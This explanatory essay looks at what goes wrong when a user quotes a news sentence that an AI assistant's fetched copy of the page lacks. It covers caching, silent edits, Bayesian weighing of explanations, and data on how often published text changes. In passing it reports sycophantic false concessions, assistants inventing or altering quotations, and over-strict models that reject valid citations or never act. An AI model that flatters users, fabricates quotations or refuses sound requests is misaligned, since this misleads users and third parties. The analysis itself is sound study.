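# How AI assistants should handle disputes over sources that have changed

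## When a user quotes text the assistant cannot find

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer many questions by searching the web and reading pages. Web pages change, and the tools that read them often return stored copies, so a user and an assistant can see versions of the same page from different days. The assistant may then say that the page doesn't contain a sentence the user quoted, even though both read their versions correctly.

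Suppose a newspaper reports that a car-parts plant will close in March 2027. A week later, an editor changes the month to June without noting the change. A worker at the plant, who read the article the day it was published, asks an assistant about redundancy pay and quotes the original sentence. The assistant fetches the article and replies that it gives the month as June. Both accurately reported the version they read.

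The assistant can also be the one with the old copy. The worker reads the article after the edit and quotes June, while the assistant's tool holds a copy from the first day, so the assistant "corrects" the worker to March. Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information* (2026), a developer blog post, describes a similar mistake. Its writer wanted to try a table feature that Slack had recently added, but Claude's fetch tool returned cached results, and Claude took outdated documentation for current.

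### Pages that change at a fixed address

A *version* is the text that one address served at one time. The plant article has two versions. However, an address can also serve different text to different visitors at the same moment. *Stories From the Past Web*, a 2017 study of archived pages, treats this as a separate category and lists a visitor's location and use of a mobile device among the causes. A worker on a phone and a vendor's data centre abroad might receive different text for an article that nobody has edited.

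*Content drift* is change in what a page contains while its address stays the same. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with link rot, in which the page vanishes. Link rot gives the reader an error message, but a page that has drifted looks ordinary, and the reader has no way of telling that it used to be different. The paper mainly covers pages that had changed so much that they no longer represented what a scholar had cited. A much smaller change can start a dispute over a quotation. In the plant article, changing one month reverses the answer and leaves the text almost identical.

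A *silent edit* is a change to published text that the publisher does not announce on the page. *Academ-AI* (2024), a study of undisclosed AI use in academic publishing, describes a journal article that contained the words "Regenerate response", a button label in ChatGPT's interface. The words later disappeared without a formal correction. By 27 September 2024 the page had a new statement that AI had been used only for proofreading, and by 20 November that statement was gone too. Anyone who quoted it in September was quoting real text, but a reader checking the page two months later could not find it.

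### How a page reaches the model

The worker opens the newspaper's site directly, but the model often starts with a search index, a catalogue of pages that a search company collected earlier. The model sends a query, and the index returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The extracts show each page as it was when it was collected, so a model that relies on them alone may answer "March" without opening the article.

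Next comes the fetch, in which a tool asks for the page at a given address. Vendors differ in where the tool looks:

- Google's tool tries the company's web index first and contacts the live site only if the index lacks the page, according to Google Cloud's *URL context*, the tool's documentation. If the index already holds the plant article, the edit reaches Gemini only after Google collects the page again.
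- AWS, Amazon's cloud business, by default serves both search and fetch from an index and cache inside its own systems.
- OpenAI gives developers live access by default, with a setting that restricts the search tool to cached and indexed results. For its agents, OpenAI offers the same choice as a "live" and a "cached" mode.
- Anthropic's tool caches results, and the company warns developers in Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation that the text may not match the latest version at the address.

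A website sends code meant for a browser, and some material can be lost when the tool converts it into plain text. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) planted unguessable codes in web pages on servers they controlled, then asked the search services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to repeat them. No service returned a code that the page supplied only through JavaScript, the programming language many sites use to fill in their text after the page loads. If the newspaper uses JavaScript to load a fact box containing the closing date, the date appears in the worker's browser but not in the text the model receives.

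The converted text then has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Developers can set a length limit beyond which Anthropic's tool cuts off a page. OpenAI caps the window for web search at 128,000 tokens (word fragments), even for models that could take more. A newer version of Anthropic's tool also lets Claude write a program to remove text that seems irrelevant before the rest of the page enters the window. A sentence can be lost at this stage even when the tool fetched the right version in full.

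The *retrieved copy* is the text the model receives from the tool. The model can search it for the worker's sentence and correctly report that the sentence is not there. But it cannot tell from this text alone whether the sentence was never in the article, was removed in an edit, or was lost during retrieval.

### Where the copies are

Several parties along this path keep copies. *HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the internet standard, defines a cache as a local store of responses. A cache can be private, serving one user and often sitting in the browser, or shared among many users. The worker's browser may still hold the March text. The newspaper may also use a delivery network, a company whose servers keep copies close to readers, and some of those servers may keep supplying the March version for a while after the edit.

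The assistant's vendor also keeps *cached copies*, which are pages it saved from earlier fetches and reuses without fetching them again. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answer one customer's question from a page they fetched for another, so the assistant's copy of the plant article may have been fetched earlier for someone else. Such a copy can remain in use for half an hour to a day or more after the page is edited.

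A *snapshot* is a dated copy of a web page in an archive such as the Internet Archive. It can sometimes show what appeared at a web address on a particular day.

The caching term "fresh" can mislead here. Under the standard, a stored response is fresh, and so can be reused, as long as its age stays within a permitted lifetime. A copy containing "March" can therefore still be fresh minutes after an editor has changed the page to "June". The standard requires a cache to state a response's age when it reuses the response without checking with the site, but assistants' answers carry no equivalent. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, which ran from September to November 2026, only Anthropic's developer interface reported when the tool had retrieved a page, and no service showed that time to the end user.

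A fuller record would include *version provenance*, meaning the address, the time of retrieval, the route (live, cached or archived), and a version number or hash. A hash is a short string computed from the text, and in practice it changes whenever the text does. Anthropic's fetch results include the address and retrieval time. *Web$hell* (2026), a research interface for AI agents that browse the web, gives every stored state of a page its own address. When an agent's action changes the page, the interface identifies the previous state and lists the files that changed. With records like these, an assistant could at least tell the worker which text it had read and when.

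### Attribution and truth

Suppose the newspaper's first report was a mistake and the company had always planned to close the plant in June. The worker is then right that the article originally gave March as the closing date, but wrong to expect the closure in March. *Attribution* concerns whether the source contained the words at a given time, which is separate from whether the words are true. An assistant that confuses the two can correctly tell the worker that the plant will close in June while misleading them about what the article originally contained.

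Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a test for whether a statement can be attributed to a source in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement *s* at time *t* is attributable to a set of passages *P* if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The test does not measure the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to other measures.

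The time *t* in this definition fixes what the statement means. "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", one of their examples, has no definite meaning unless we know when it was said. But *t* does not date the passage, which also needs a date if the page changes. Call the article as first published *P*₁ and the edited article *P*₂, and let *s* be "the plant will close in March 2027". Then "According to *P*₁, *s*" is true and "According to *P*₂, *s*" is false, but neither result establishes when the plant will close. A worker who writes "the article says March" has not specified which version they mean, nor has an assistant that replies "the article says June". Much of the quarrel comes from that omission.

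Quotation is also stricter than attribution because a quotation has to match the source's words. Rashkin and colleagues accept statements that follow from a passage by ordinary reasoning. For example, a paragraph with Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, though no sentence in it gives his age. Users sometimes get the substance roughly right and the words wrong, and so do lawyers. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, reproduces an error from a real court filing that cites an existing case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, and attributes to it a sentence on lawyers' duty to supervise that is not in the opinion, although it resembles principles that the *Zubulake* rulings discuss. A complete copy of a published opinion can settle whether a quotation is in it because the text is fixed, but a single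 copy of a news page cannot, because the page may have changed.

### False denial and false concession

An assistant commits a *false denial* when it says or implies that a genuine quotation was never in the source. It can do this without accusing the user of anything. If the user's quotation is genuine, correcting them with "The article actually says June" is a false denial, because it naturally implies that they got it wrong.

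A *false concession* is the opposite mistake, in which the assistant accepts a quotation that was never in the source. Suppose a colleague of the worker quotes the article as giving April, a month that no version contained. If the assistant apologises and agrees, it has made a false concession. The worker and the colleague look alike to the assistant, since each quotes a sentence missing from the retrieved copy.

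These errors harm different people. A false denial may lead the worker to distrust an accurate memory or drop a quotation they needed, perhaps as evidence of what the company was telling the press in the first week. It also helps any publisher who wants an edit to go unnoticed. When the assistant has the older copy, the harm is more practical, because the worker may come away with an outdated closing date. A false concession wrongs the newspaper by making it seem to have printed something it didn't, and it misleads anyone the colleague sends the quotation to with the assistant's apparent confirmation.

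An assistant made more suspicious of quotations will tend to accept fewer false ones but reject more genuine ones. Verma measured a similar trade-off by giving fourteen model configurations passages of legal text and the page each passage cited. In the hardest condition, the case was right but the page number was wrong. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6 percent of these errors but rejected 34.9 percent of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5 percent of the errors and rejected 4.1 percent of valid citations. Telling models to check the cited page raised both rates. These results are only loosely comparable to the plant article case, because Verma's models were given the cited page and misread it. A model that reads perfectly can still deny the worker's quotation if its tool never supplied the version that contained it.

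*Sycophancy*, which means giving a user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants, is an obvious cause of false concessions, but stubbornness is not the remedy. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), which tests assistants in extended conversations with a simulated user, marks a model down for abandoning a supported position because the user insists, and also for refusing to move when the user produces good evidence. In its running example, a team lead believes that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The assistant should not change its answer because the lead says "I need you to take my side", but it should change it if shown a verified message in which the colleague admits it. Revising an answer in light of information supplied during the conversation is called *in-context updating*.

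The worker's quotation is stronger evidence than the plea because it is specific, but weaker than the verified message because the assistant has not verified it. Partial belief is sensible, and it should meet the standard of *calibration*, meaning that stated confidence matches how often one is right. If an assistant gives each of a hundred disputed quotations a 70 percent chance of having appeared in an earlier version, about seventy of them should have appeared in one.

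Little published research tests this exact dispute, in which the user has a genuine earlier version and the model has a later one. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, including those of Verma and of Pulipaka and colleagues. *TrustMI* (2026), a study of how assistants trust their users, includes requests that rest on material the assistant cannot check, such as a message that the user quotes from the other side of a dispute. That resembles the worker's position, but the assistant in the study has no conflicting copy to weigh against the user's word. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) inserts a false value in search results and records whether the model repeats it or warns the user. Its scoring treats one value as authoritative and the inserted one as wrong. The plant article has two authentic values, March for its first week and June after that, and this kind of scoring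 could not credit a reply that gives both with their dates.

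## What the missing text is evidence of

The worker quotes "the plant will close in March 2027", and the retrieved copy doesn't contain that sentence. Five explanations fit:

- The page changed. The worker read a version with the sentence in it, and the assistant's copy comes from before or after that version.
- The retrieved copy is incomplete. The page has the sentence, but the tool lost it on the way to the model.
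- The quotation comes from another page or edition, such as a sister paper's report of the same closure.
- The worker misquoted, perhaps by remembering the wrong month.
- Somebody invented the quotation. That could be the worker, a colleague who passed it on, or another AI assistant.

If the page changed or the copy is incomplete, the article did contain the words, and the assistant risks wrongly denying it. Under the other three explanations, the assistant risks wrongly conceding that the article contained them, although a worker who mixed up two pages still quoted real text.

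### How far the absence shifts the probabilities

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the probability of a hypothesis. In the general form set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), you compare two hypotheses by taking the ratio of their probabilities before the evidence and multiplying it by how much better one predicts the evidence than the other. The probability before the evidence is the *prior*, and the probability after it is the *posterior*. With several rival hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, and evidence E, the rule is:

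Pr(Hᵢ | E) = Pr(E | Hᵢ) × Pr(Hᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ [Pr(E | Hⱼ) × Pr(Hⱼ)]

Here Pr(E | H) is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. The sum runs over all the hypotheses and makes the posteriors add up to 1.

In a hypothetical group of a hundred users who each quote a sentence from a news page, eighty quote accurately and the sentence is still there. The assistant fails to find the sentence in the other twenty cases. In five the page has changed, in five the copy is incomplete, in three the user has the wrong page, in six the user has misquoted, and in one the quotation is invented. The posterior probability of each explanation is its share of those twenty cases. These numbers are illustrative, as are all the probabilities and costs below.

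| Explanation | Prior | Sentence missing | Sentence missing, update notice present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and still on the page | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Page changed | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Copy incomplete | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Another page or edition | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Misquoted | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Invented | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The last column assumes that the article carries a dated update notice, and that such a notice is ten times as likely if the page changed as under any other explanation. The five changed pages then count as fifty, against fifteen for the rest, so the probability that the page changed is 50/65, or about 0.77.

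When the sentence is missing and there is no other information, misquotation is the most likely single explanation. But a changed page and an incomplete copy together have a probability of 0.50, so an assistant that told the worker the article never said March would be wrong half the time. The search lowers the probability that the article had contained the words from 0.90 to 0.50, which counts against the worker but is far from proof.

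Philosophers of science have a similar dispute about when absence of evidence is evidence of absence. In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer describes a "Probabilistic View", which says that absence counts against a hypothesis when we would strongly expect to find the evidence if the hypothesis were true. Brewer objects that this view doesn't make sense of how scientists reason about the deep past, where they often have no such expectation. Brewer argues instead that an appeal to absence is useful because it gives researchers a framework for investigating the auxiliary hypotheses behind it. In the plant dispute, an assistant can investigate two such hypotheses, that the copy is complete and that it shows the version the worker read.

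### Making sure that the sentence is missing

The zero in the table's top row is correct only if the search is perfect. If the model overlooks one in twenty sentences that are there, it will report four of the eighty accurate quotations as missing, along with the twenty that really are. When it reports a sentence missing, the chance that the sentence is in the copy is then 4 in 24, or about 17 percent. A program that searches for the exact string won't overlook it, but may reject a genuine quotation because of a trivial difference.

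Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, ran into this when they checked a model's quotations from Canadian statutes. The model often joined the opening words of a provision to a later subparagraph and left out the text between, which is a legitimate way to quote a statute. A plain string search would have classed these quotations as fabricated. They therefore graded each match:

- exact
- identical apart from spacing and emphasis
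- identical once quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation are gone
- assembled from separate fragments that all occur word for word
- partial, with at least half of the fragments found
- unsupported

When they later tested their own fine-tuned model with the statute provided, 68.9 percent of its 344 quotations matched word for word and 80.2 percent could be traced by the looser standards. A strict search would have missed the difference, about one quotation in nine. Brackets cause a similar problem. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a benchmark for detecting errors in legal citations, gives the example of a lawyer who writes "[W]here" to mark a change in capitalization. It tells the checker to leave that word out of the search.

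Faulty checking can make real citations look fabricated. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved, and took this as a sign of widespread fabrication. A second audit, published in November as *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), went back to the papers' source files. Of the 939 citations flagged the first time, 652 resolved to the cited work and none was found to be fabricated. The original program had read the references from PDFs, where missing spaces joined identifiers to the text after them. The new audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14 percent.

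İlter's second audit also separates references that were "not found", where every lookup finished without a match, from those "not checked", where a lookup failed. An assistant searching an article for a sentence needs the same distinction, because a sentence's absence from the full article supports a very different reply than its absence from the part the tool returned.

### Observations that separate the explanations

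If the copy says "the plant will close in June 2027", the near match makes an invented quotation or a wrong page less likely. It doesn't help much with the choice between a changed page and a misquotation, because either could produce it. If a near match is ten times as likely under these two explanations as under the others, the probability of a changed page rises to 0.42 and that of a misquotation to 0.50. The kind of difference is more informative. A different month in otherwise identical wording looks like an editor's correction, while "shut down" in place of "close" looks like a slip of memory. A near match doesn't rule out fabrication either. İlter's first automatic pass classed eight of the thirteen fabricated references as partial matches, because their titles resembled those of real works.

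An update notice is stronger evidence of a change when fewer unchanged pages carry one. If a site stamps "updated" on everything it publishes, the assistant learns almost nothing from the notice. A missing notice is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because some edits are made without one. If 30 percent of changed pages and 3 percent of unchanged pages carry a notice, a notice is still ten times as likely on a changed page, but finding none lowers the probability of a change only from 0.25 to 0.19.

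Knowing when a copy was retrieved helps if the assistant also knows when the worker read the article, which it usually has to ask. The chance of an edit grows with the time between the two readings. A page with a 1 percent chance of changing on any given day has about a 7 percent chance of changing within a week, and almost no chance of changing within ten minutes. If the copy was retrieved before the worker read the article, the copy may be the outdated version.

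A page that breaks off mid-sentence suggests an incomplete copy. If the tool dropped 40 percent of the text, then 40 percent of the accurate quotations still on the page will be missing from the copy. Under the priors above, knowing this raises the probability of an incomplete copy from 0.25 to 0.69.

But the cut often leaves no visible trace, and models are bad at noticing gaps. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether models could tell a flawed clinical note from a correct version of it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge setups scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. The model caught more omissions when it first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but it still missed most of them.

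The assistant is therefore better able to tell whether a copy contains a particular sentence than whether anything is missing from it. *AbsenceBench* (2025), another test of whether models notice removed text, found that models did much better when a placeholder marked each gap. Fetch tools could add a placeholder wherever they cut text from a page.

A second copy can be the strongest evidence. If it contains the worker's sentence and is a faithful copy of the page, it settles the attribution question. If it lacks the sentence, its weight depends on its date and on whether it is a separate copy. A second request to the same tool may return the same stored file, which would add no evidence.

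### When another check pays

The assistant doesn't always need to find out which explanation is right. It needs to choose a reply, and some mistakes cost more than others. Let *g* be the probability that the article contained the words at some time, *D* the cost of a false denial and *C* the cost of a false concession. Let *k* be the cost of one more check that settles the matter, such as a wait for another fetch or a question that the worker has to answer. The expected costs are:

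- deny the quotation: *gD*
- accept it: (1 − *g*)*C*
- check: *k*

Checking is the cheapest option when *k* is smaller than both of the others, which happens when

*k*/*D* < *g* < 1 − *k*/*C*

The assistant should deny the quotation when *g* is below that range and accept it when *g* is above. If *D* = 10, *C* = 6 and *k* = 1, the range runs from 0.10 to 0.83. With the sentence missing and *g* at 0.50, denying has an expected loss of 5, accepting 3 and checking 1. An update notice raises *g* to 0.85, just enough to accept without checking. But if the worker wants to use the quotation in a legal claim, the loss from a false concession might be 20, which raises the upper limit to 0.95 and makes checking worthwhile again.

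*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) derives thresholds in the same way for robots that must choose whether to carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. It assigns a loss of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking about a clear one. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should carry it out only when the probability that it is clear is above 18/19. In text-based tests with three small models, the method executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. Its average loss on household instructions was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for the simpler methods.

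These thresholds require a graded probability. Derner found that ten sampled answers from a model often agree unanimously, so a confidence score based only on the vote stays the same. If that score is below the threshold, the robot never acts. For this reason, two of the six model configurations never carried out a clear instruction. An assistant with equally coarse confidence would give the same reply to every missing quotation. Stating the penalties for errors in the prompt may not help much. Derner cites earlier work in which this barely changed how often models abstained, or changed it in the right direction but by far too little.

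Real checks often fail to settle anything. Suppose a check succeeds with probability *s*, whether or not the quotation is genuine, and otherwise leaves the assistant where it was. It pays when

*k* < *s* × min[*gD*, (1 − *g*)*C*]

With the numbers above, the smaller expected cost is 3, so the check is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than one time in three. The right-hand side is the *value of information*, which is how much knowing more before acting improves the expected result. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use the same rule to decide when an AI agent should question its user. The agent estimates the value of each possible question, subtracts the cost of asking, and acts without asking if none of the results is positive. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models people's choice between acting and asking in terms of expected regret, which is how much worse they expect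 to do than if they had known the truth.

The worker can also reply, which can reduce the harm of a false denial. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, found that asking first often brings no benefit when users can easily correct an assistant afterwards. Suppose seven in ten wrongly contradicted workers object, and the loss in those cases is 1 instead of 10. The average loss from a false denial falls to 3.7, so the assistant can deny a quotation when the probability that it is genuine is as high as 0.27, instead of 0.10.

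I would not expect false concessions to get the same correction, because a worker who hears agreement has no reason to object.

 False concessions therefore keep their full cost, and the upper limit stays where it was.

### How much depends on the priors

Nobody has measured these priors for users' quotations, and they must differ between kinds of source. Each row of the table below changes one assumption and adjusts the prior for "accurate and still on the page" to keep the total the same. The prior probability that the source has changed is 0.40 for the live blog and zero for the court opinion. In the last row, the worker got the quotation from another AI assistant, which raises the combined prior for misquotation and invention from 0.07 to 0.13.

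| Source of the quotation | Page changed | Copy incomplete | Another page | Misquoted or invented | Article once contained the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News article | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Live blog | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Published court opinion | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| News article, quoted by another assistant | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

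The 0.13 comes from a BBC study in which journalists found that 13 percent of the quotations AI assistants attributed to BBC articles were altered or did not appear in the article cited, according to Nieman Lab. That figure probably overstates the rate of misquotation, since it could include real quotations credited to the wrong article. A larger follow-up by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), found that assistants misrepresented news in every language and on every platform tested. For medical journals, *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, by Baethge and Jergas, combines studies of how often authors misrepresent the works they cite. It counts errors of content, however, so its results can't simply be used as a rate for wrong wording.

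The case for checking holds up fairly well despite this uncertainty. With the original costs, every row of the table falls between 0.10 and 0.83. A flat denial of a quotation from a news article would be justified only if the priors for a changed page and an incomplete copy totaled about 0.01, rather than 0.10. A single copy of a news page rarely justifies a figure that low.

### The user's word as evidence

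The worker's statement is testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a disagreement among philosophers over whether testimony is a basic source of justification or depends on other sources, such as perception, memory and inference. If it is basic, the assistant can believe the worker unless it has a good reason not to, and a missing sentence is a good reason only if the copy is likely to show the same version. Otherwise, the assistant needs grounds for trust, such as how often people quote news pages accurately. The calculation here uses the second approach, with a track record as its prior.

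The priors already account for the worker's claim, so the assistant shouldn't count it again each time the worker repeats it. A worker who misremembers the month is about as likely to insist on it as one who remembers correctly. Details are better evidence, such as when the worker read the article, or a whole pasted paragraph that matches the retrieved copy except for the month, though anyone with the page could have altered that paragraph.

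A second reader can also help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement notes that if disagreement from equally well-placed people should lower our confidence, their agreement should probably raise it. If a colleague who hasn't talked to the worker also remembers March, that is evidence that the page changed, because people who misremember "June" would not all remember the same wrong month.

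The philosophical debate about disagreement mostly concerns *epistemic peers*, people with the same evidence and equal ability to assess it. David Christensen and Adam Elga have defended conciliatory views, on which peers who disagree should move their opinions closer together. Thomas Kelly has put more weight on what the original evidence supports, which can allow the person who judged it correctly to keep their view. The debate continues, and Justin's *More Hope for Conciliationism* defends conciliation against critics who considered it beyond saving.

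The worker and the assistant are not peers in this sense, because they have read different texts. Their reports can both be true, so they don't need to compromise. The worker is better placed to know what was on their screen, and the assistant to know what is in its copy. The worker's objection gives the assistant a reason to doubt that the article always said June, but not to doubt that its copy says June, which it can confirm by searching the text again.

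The assistant and the worker should share their evidence before either gives way. The assistant can say which text it has and when the tool retrieved it, and the worker can say when they read the article and whether they kept a copy. If both then looked at the same dated copy and still disagreed about the month, they would have a real peer disagreement, which a text search would settle.

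## How often published text changes

Volunteers have been saving successive versions of news stories since at least 2006. *NewsEdits* (Spangher, Ren and colleagues, 2022) combines two such collections into a dataset of 1.2 million articles and 4.6 million versions, published from 2006 to 2021 by 22 English- and French-language outlets in the United States, Britain and Canada.

### Edits to news articles

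The median article in the dataset had two updates, but outlets vary widely. *NewsEdits* (Spangher and May, 2021), an earlier technical report on the same data, gives counts for each outlet that work out to about nine versions per article for the Toronto Star and 1.5 for Fox News. The collection method may also matter. One collection has 4.0 versions per BBC article and the other has 2.3, though they cover different years.

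To find out what changed, a program compares each version with the next and looks for a partner for every sentence. It scores a possible pair by taking each word in sentence *x*, finding the most similar word in sentence *y*, and averaging the results:

Sim(*x*, *y*) = (1/|*x*|) Σᵢ maxⱼ φ(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ)

Here |*x*| is the number of words in *x*, and φ measures how similar two words are. If φ is 1 for the same word and 0 otherwise, "The plant will close in March 2027" and its June replacement score 6/7, or 0.86, so the program would probably treat them as one edited sentence. Unmatched old sentences count as deletions and unmatched new ones as additions. The score is computed in one direction because editors sometimes merge two short sentences into a long one. Every word of a short sentence then has a match in the long one, so the program doesn't count the merger as two deletions.

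Spangher and colleagues classed 17.6 percent of sentences as edited and 3.6 percent as deleted across successive versions, so an update alters or removes about one sentence in five on average. But that figure seems to depend heavily on how the program matches sentences. Spangher and May had earlier counted 8.9 million changed sentences in almost the same set of articles, whereas Spangher and colleagues counted 26.6 million.

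Deleted sentences are often ones a reader might want to quote. Half of them contained a quotation, compared with 39 percent of unchanged sentences. Edits can also change the facts. In a sample of 432,329 edited sentences, about one in six reported an event that differed between versions, as when "injured" became "died" (43.5 percent reported an event, and the event differed in 37.1 percent of those).

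At outlets known for breaking news, the median time to an update was under two hours, so a user who reads a story at breakfast and an assistant that fetches it at lunch could easily have different versions.

In *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues saved 608,723 articles from 17 publishers soon after publication and fetched them again at the end of a nine-month collection period. The text of 27 percent had changed. This could be an undercount, since comparing two copies misses any edit the publisher later reversed. Where publishers gave both a publication time and an update time, most edited articles had changed within the first couple of days.

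The edits were usually small, changing a paragraph by 13.8 percent on average, but a small edit can reverse the meaning. In one article about the war in Ukraine, Russian officials were moving people from Kherson to the "western" side of the Dnipro, which a later version changed to "eastern". Tsoukaladelis and colleagues used GPT-3, an early language model, to check whether the new text followed from the old in 500 changed paragraphs from each publisher. At most publishers, 15 to 25 percent of the new paragraphs did not.

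### Whether publishers announce the change

Of the 166,712 articles that changed, 40.5 percent carried some notice of an update, so about three in five were edited without one. Fewer than 5 percent had an editor's note or another explicit correction. The table shows the share of changed articles with each kind of notice at six of the publishers.

| Publisher | Generic "updated" notice | Explicit note or correction |
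|---|---|---|
| CNN | 97.7% | 25% |
| Fox News | none found | 10.2% |
| Washington Post | 35.6% | 2.4% |
| The Guardian | 100% | 0.7% |
| New York Times | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| BBC | none found | none found |

The Guardian's notice appears only if the reader clicks on the article's timestamp. Some publishers put an "updated" tag on most of their articles, including ones in which Tsoukaladelis and colleagues detected no change. The researchers don't report how many unchanged articles had the tag.

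Editors disagree about which changes need a notice. A 2020 white paper from the Reynolds Journalism Institute, drawing on interviews with staff at the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times, describes editors who defend unannounced rewrites as improvements and critics who call them stealth editing. *The second draft of history*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, recommends that publishers admit the original error whenever they correct a fact, but accepts that they will rewrite stories as news develops. It criticizes the New York Times over its obituary of the rocket scientist Yvonne Brill, which opened by praising her beef stroganoff. After complaints, the newspaper removed the line without a note.

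The plant article shows why this rule can be hard to apply. If the newspaper got the month wrong, the change to June is a correction and needs a note. If the company moved the date, the editor is updating a developing story. The worker and the assistant would see the same two texts in either case.

### Drift at cited addresses

Studies of links cover more kinds of page and longer periods, but they define change differently. Jones and colleagues took links from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012 and searched 19 web archives for copies of each linked page from just before and just after the article appeared. If the two copies matched on four measures of text similarity, the researchers assumed that the article's author had seen the same text. They then compared that text with the live page in August 2015. Of 241,091 links, 76 percent led to text that had changed.

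Only about a quarter of the pages cited in 2012 were unchanged by 2015, with any measurable difference counted as a change, but 60 to 70 percent scored above 80 out of 100 for similarity. The method leaves out pages that were already changing around the publication date, so it probably misses many of the fastest-changing ones.

John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain used a much looser standard in CJR's *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks* (2021). Their reviewers opened 4,500 working links from New York Times articles and counted a page as drifted only if it no longer gave the information the article had referred to. For example, a link to a New York City Council member's page now led to the page of that member's successor. By this standard, 13 percent of the pages had drifted, ranging from 4 percent for links published in 2019 to 25 percent for those from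 2009.

Neither standard fits a dispute over a quotation. Jones and colleagues would count a new line in the footer as drift, even if the worker's sentence were still there. Bowers and colleagues might well count the plant article as intact even without that sentence, because it still reports the closure.

In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) tested whether web pages still supported the claims they were cited for. The claims came from ExpertQA, a collection of expert-checked answers with supporting passages saved in 2023. Zhang fetched the cited pages again in October 2026 and had a language model judge whether the support remained. At first, 21.9 percent of 1,254 claims seemed to have lost their support. But many of the fetched pages were error messages, bot checks or empty frames that the server had sent with status code 200, which signals success. After Zhang excluded these,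 the figure fell to 5.8 percent of 981 claims. Jones and colleagues also relied on whatever text the live address returned, so failed fetches may account for part of their 76 percent.

Most pages cited by AI search tools seem to stay the same from one day to the next. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) asked Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini about bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear on nine consecutive days. A program computed a checksum from the readable text of each cited page and compared it with the previous day's. Among the most-cited sites, the great majority of these comparisons showed no change, though Sielinski gives no exact share. Some sites, including Runner's World, showed a change every day, probably because of advertisements or timestamps. A different checksum therefore doesn't prove that anyone edited the article, although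 a matching one rules out an edit. Pages on these topics also probably change more slowly than breaking news.

Pages also disappear. Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38 percent of pages collected in 2013 were gone by October 2023, as were 8 percent of those collected earlier that year. Pew counted only missing pages, not pages whose text had changed. A missing page is less likely to cause a false denial because the tool usually receives an error, but some servers return a success code instead. In Zhang's study, 11.8 percent of the cited addresses were dead judging by status codes alone, or 16.0 percent including error pages, substitute pages and parked domains that returned a success code.

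### Journals, encyclopedias and official pages

Scientific journals have stricter norms than newspapers. Publishers normally attach a notice to a corrected article, explaining what changed and why. *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless documents 163 articles that publishers changed without one. About 100 of these changes affected content such as text, data or figures, and most of the rest affected details such as author names, funding statements or editorial records. Elsevier had told the researchers that it does not correct articles without a formal notice, but their latest update includes three Elsevier articles whose images were replaced without a notice.

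These cases can't be used to estimate how often published text changes, because the researchers found them through tips, their own reading and searches of PubPeer, a site where scientists discuss published papers, and assume that they have found only a small minority. Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?* (2025) reports that in 17 of the first 131 cases, the article later went back to its original version. Someone who quoted the altered text in the meantime could find it in neither the original version nor the current one.

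Wikipedia articles don't usually mention edits in the text, but readers can compare versions in each article's public history. Spangher and colleagues cite earlier research showing that Wikipedia edits tend to concern syntax or style, so a changed sentence there may be less likely to mean a changed fact than one in a news article. For Grokipedia, xAI's AI-generated encyclopedia, *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) compares 69 articles from November 2025 with their September 2026 versions. The median length rose by 0.7 percent, although some articles changed substantially. Many sentences in an article can change without affecting its length, so this figure is little help in judging how often quoted text changes.

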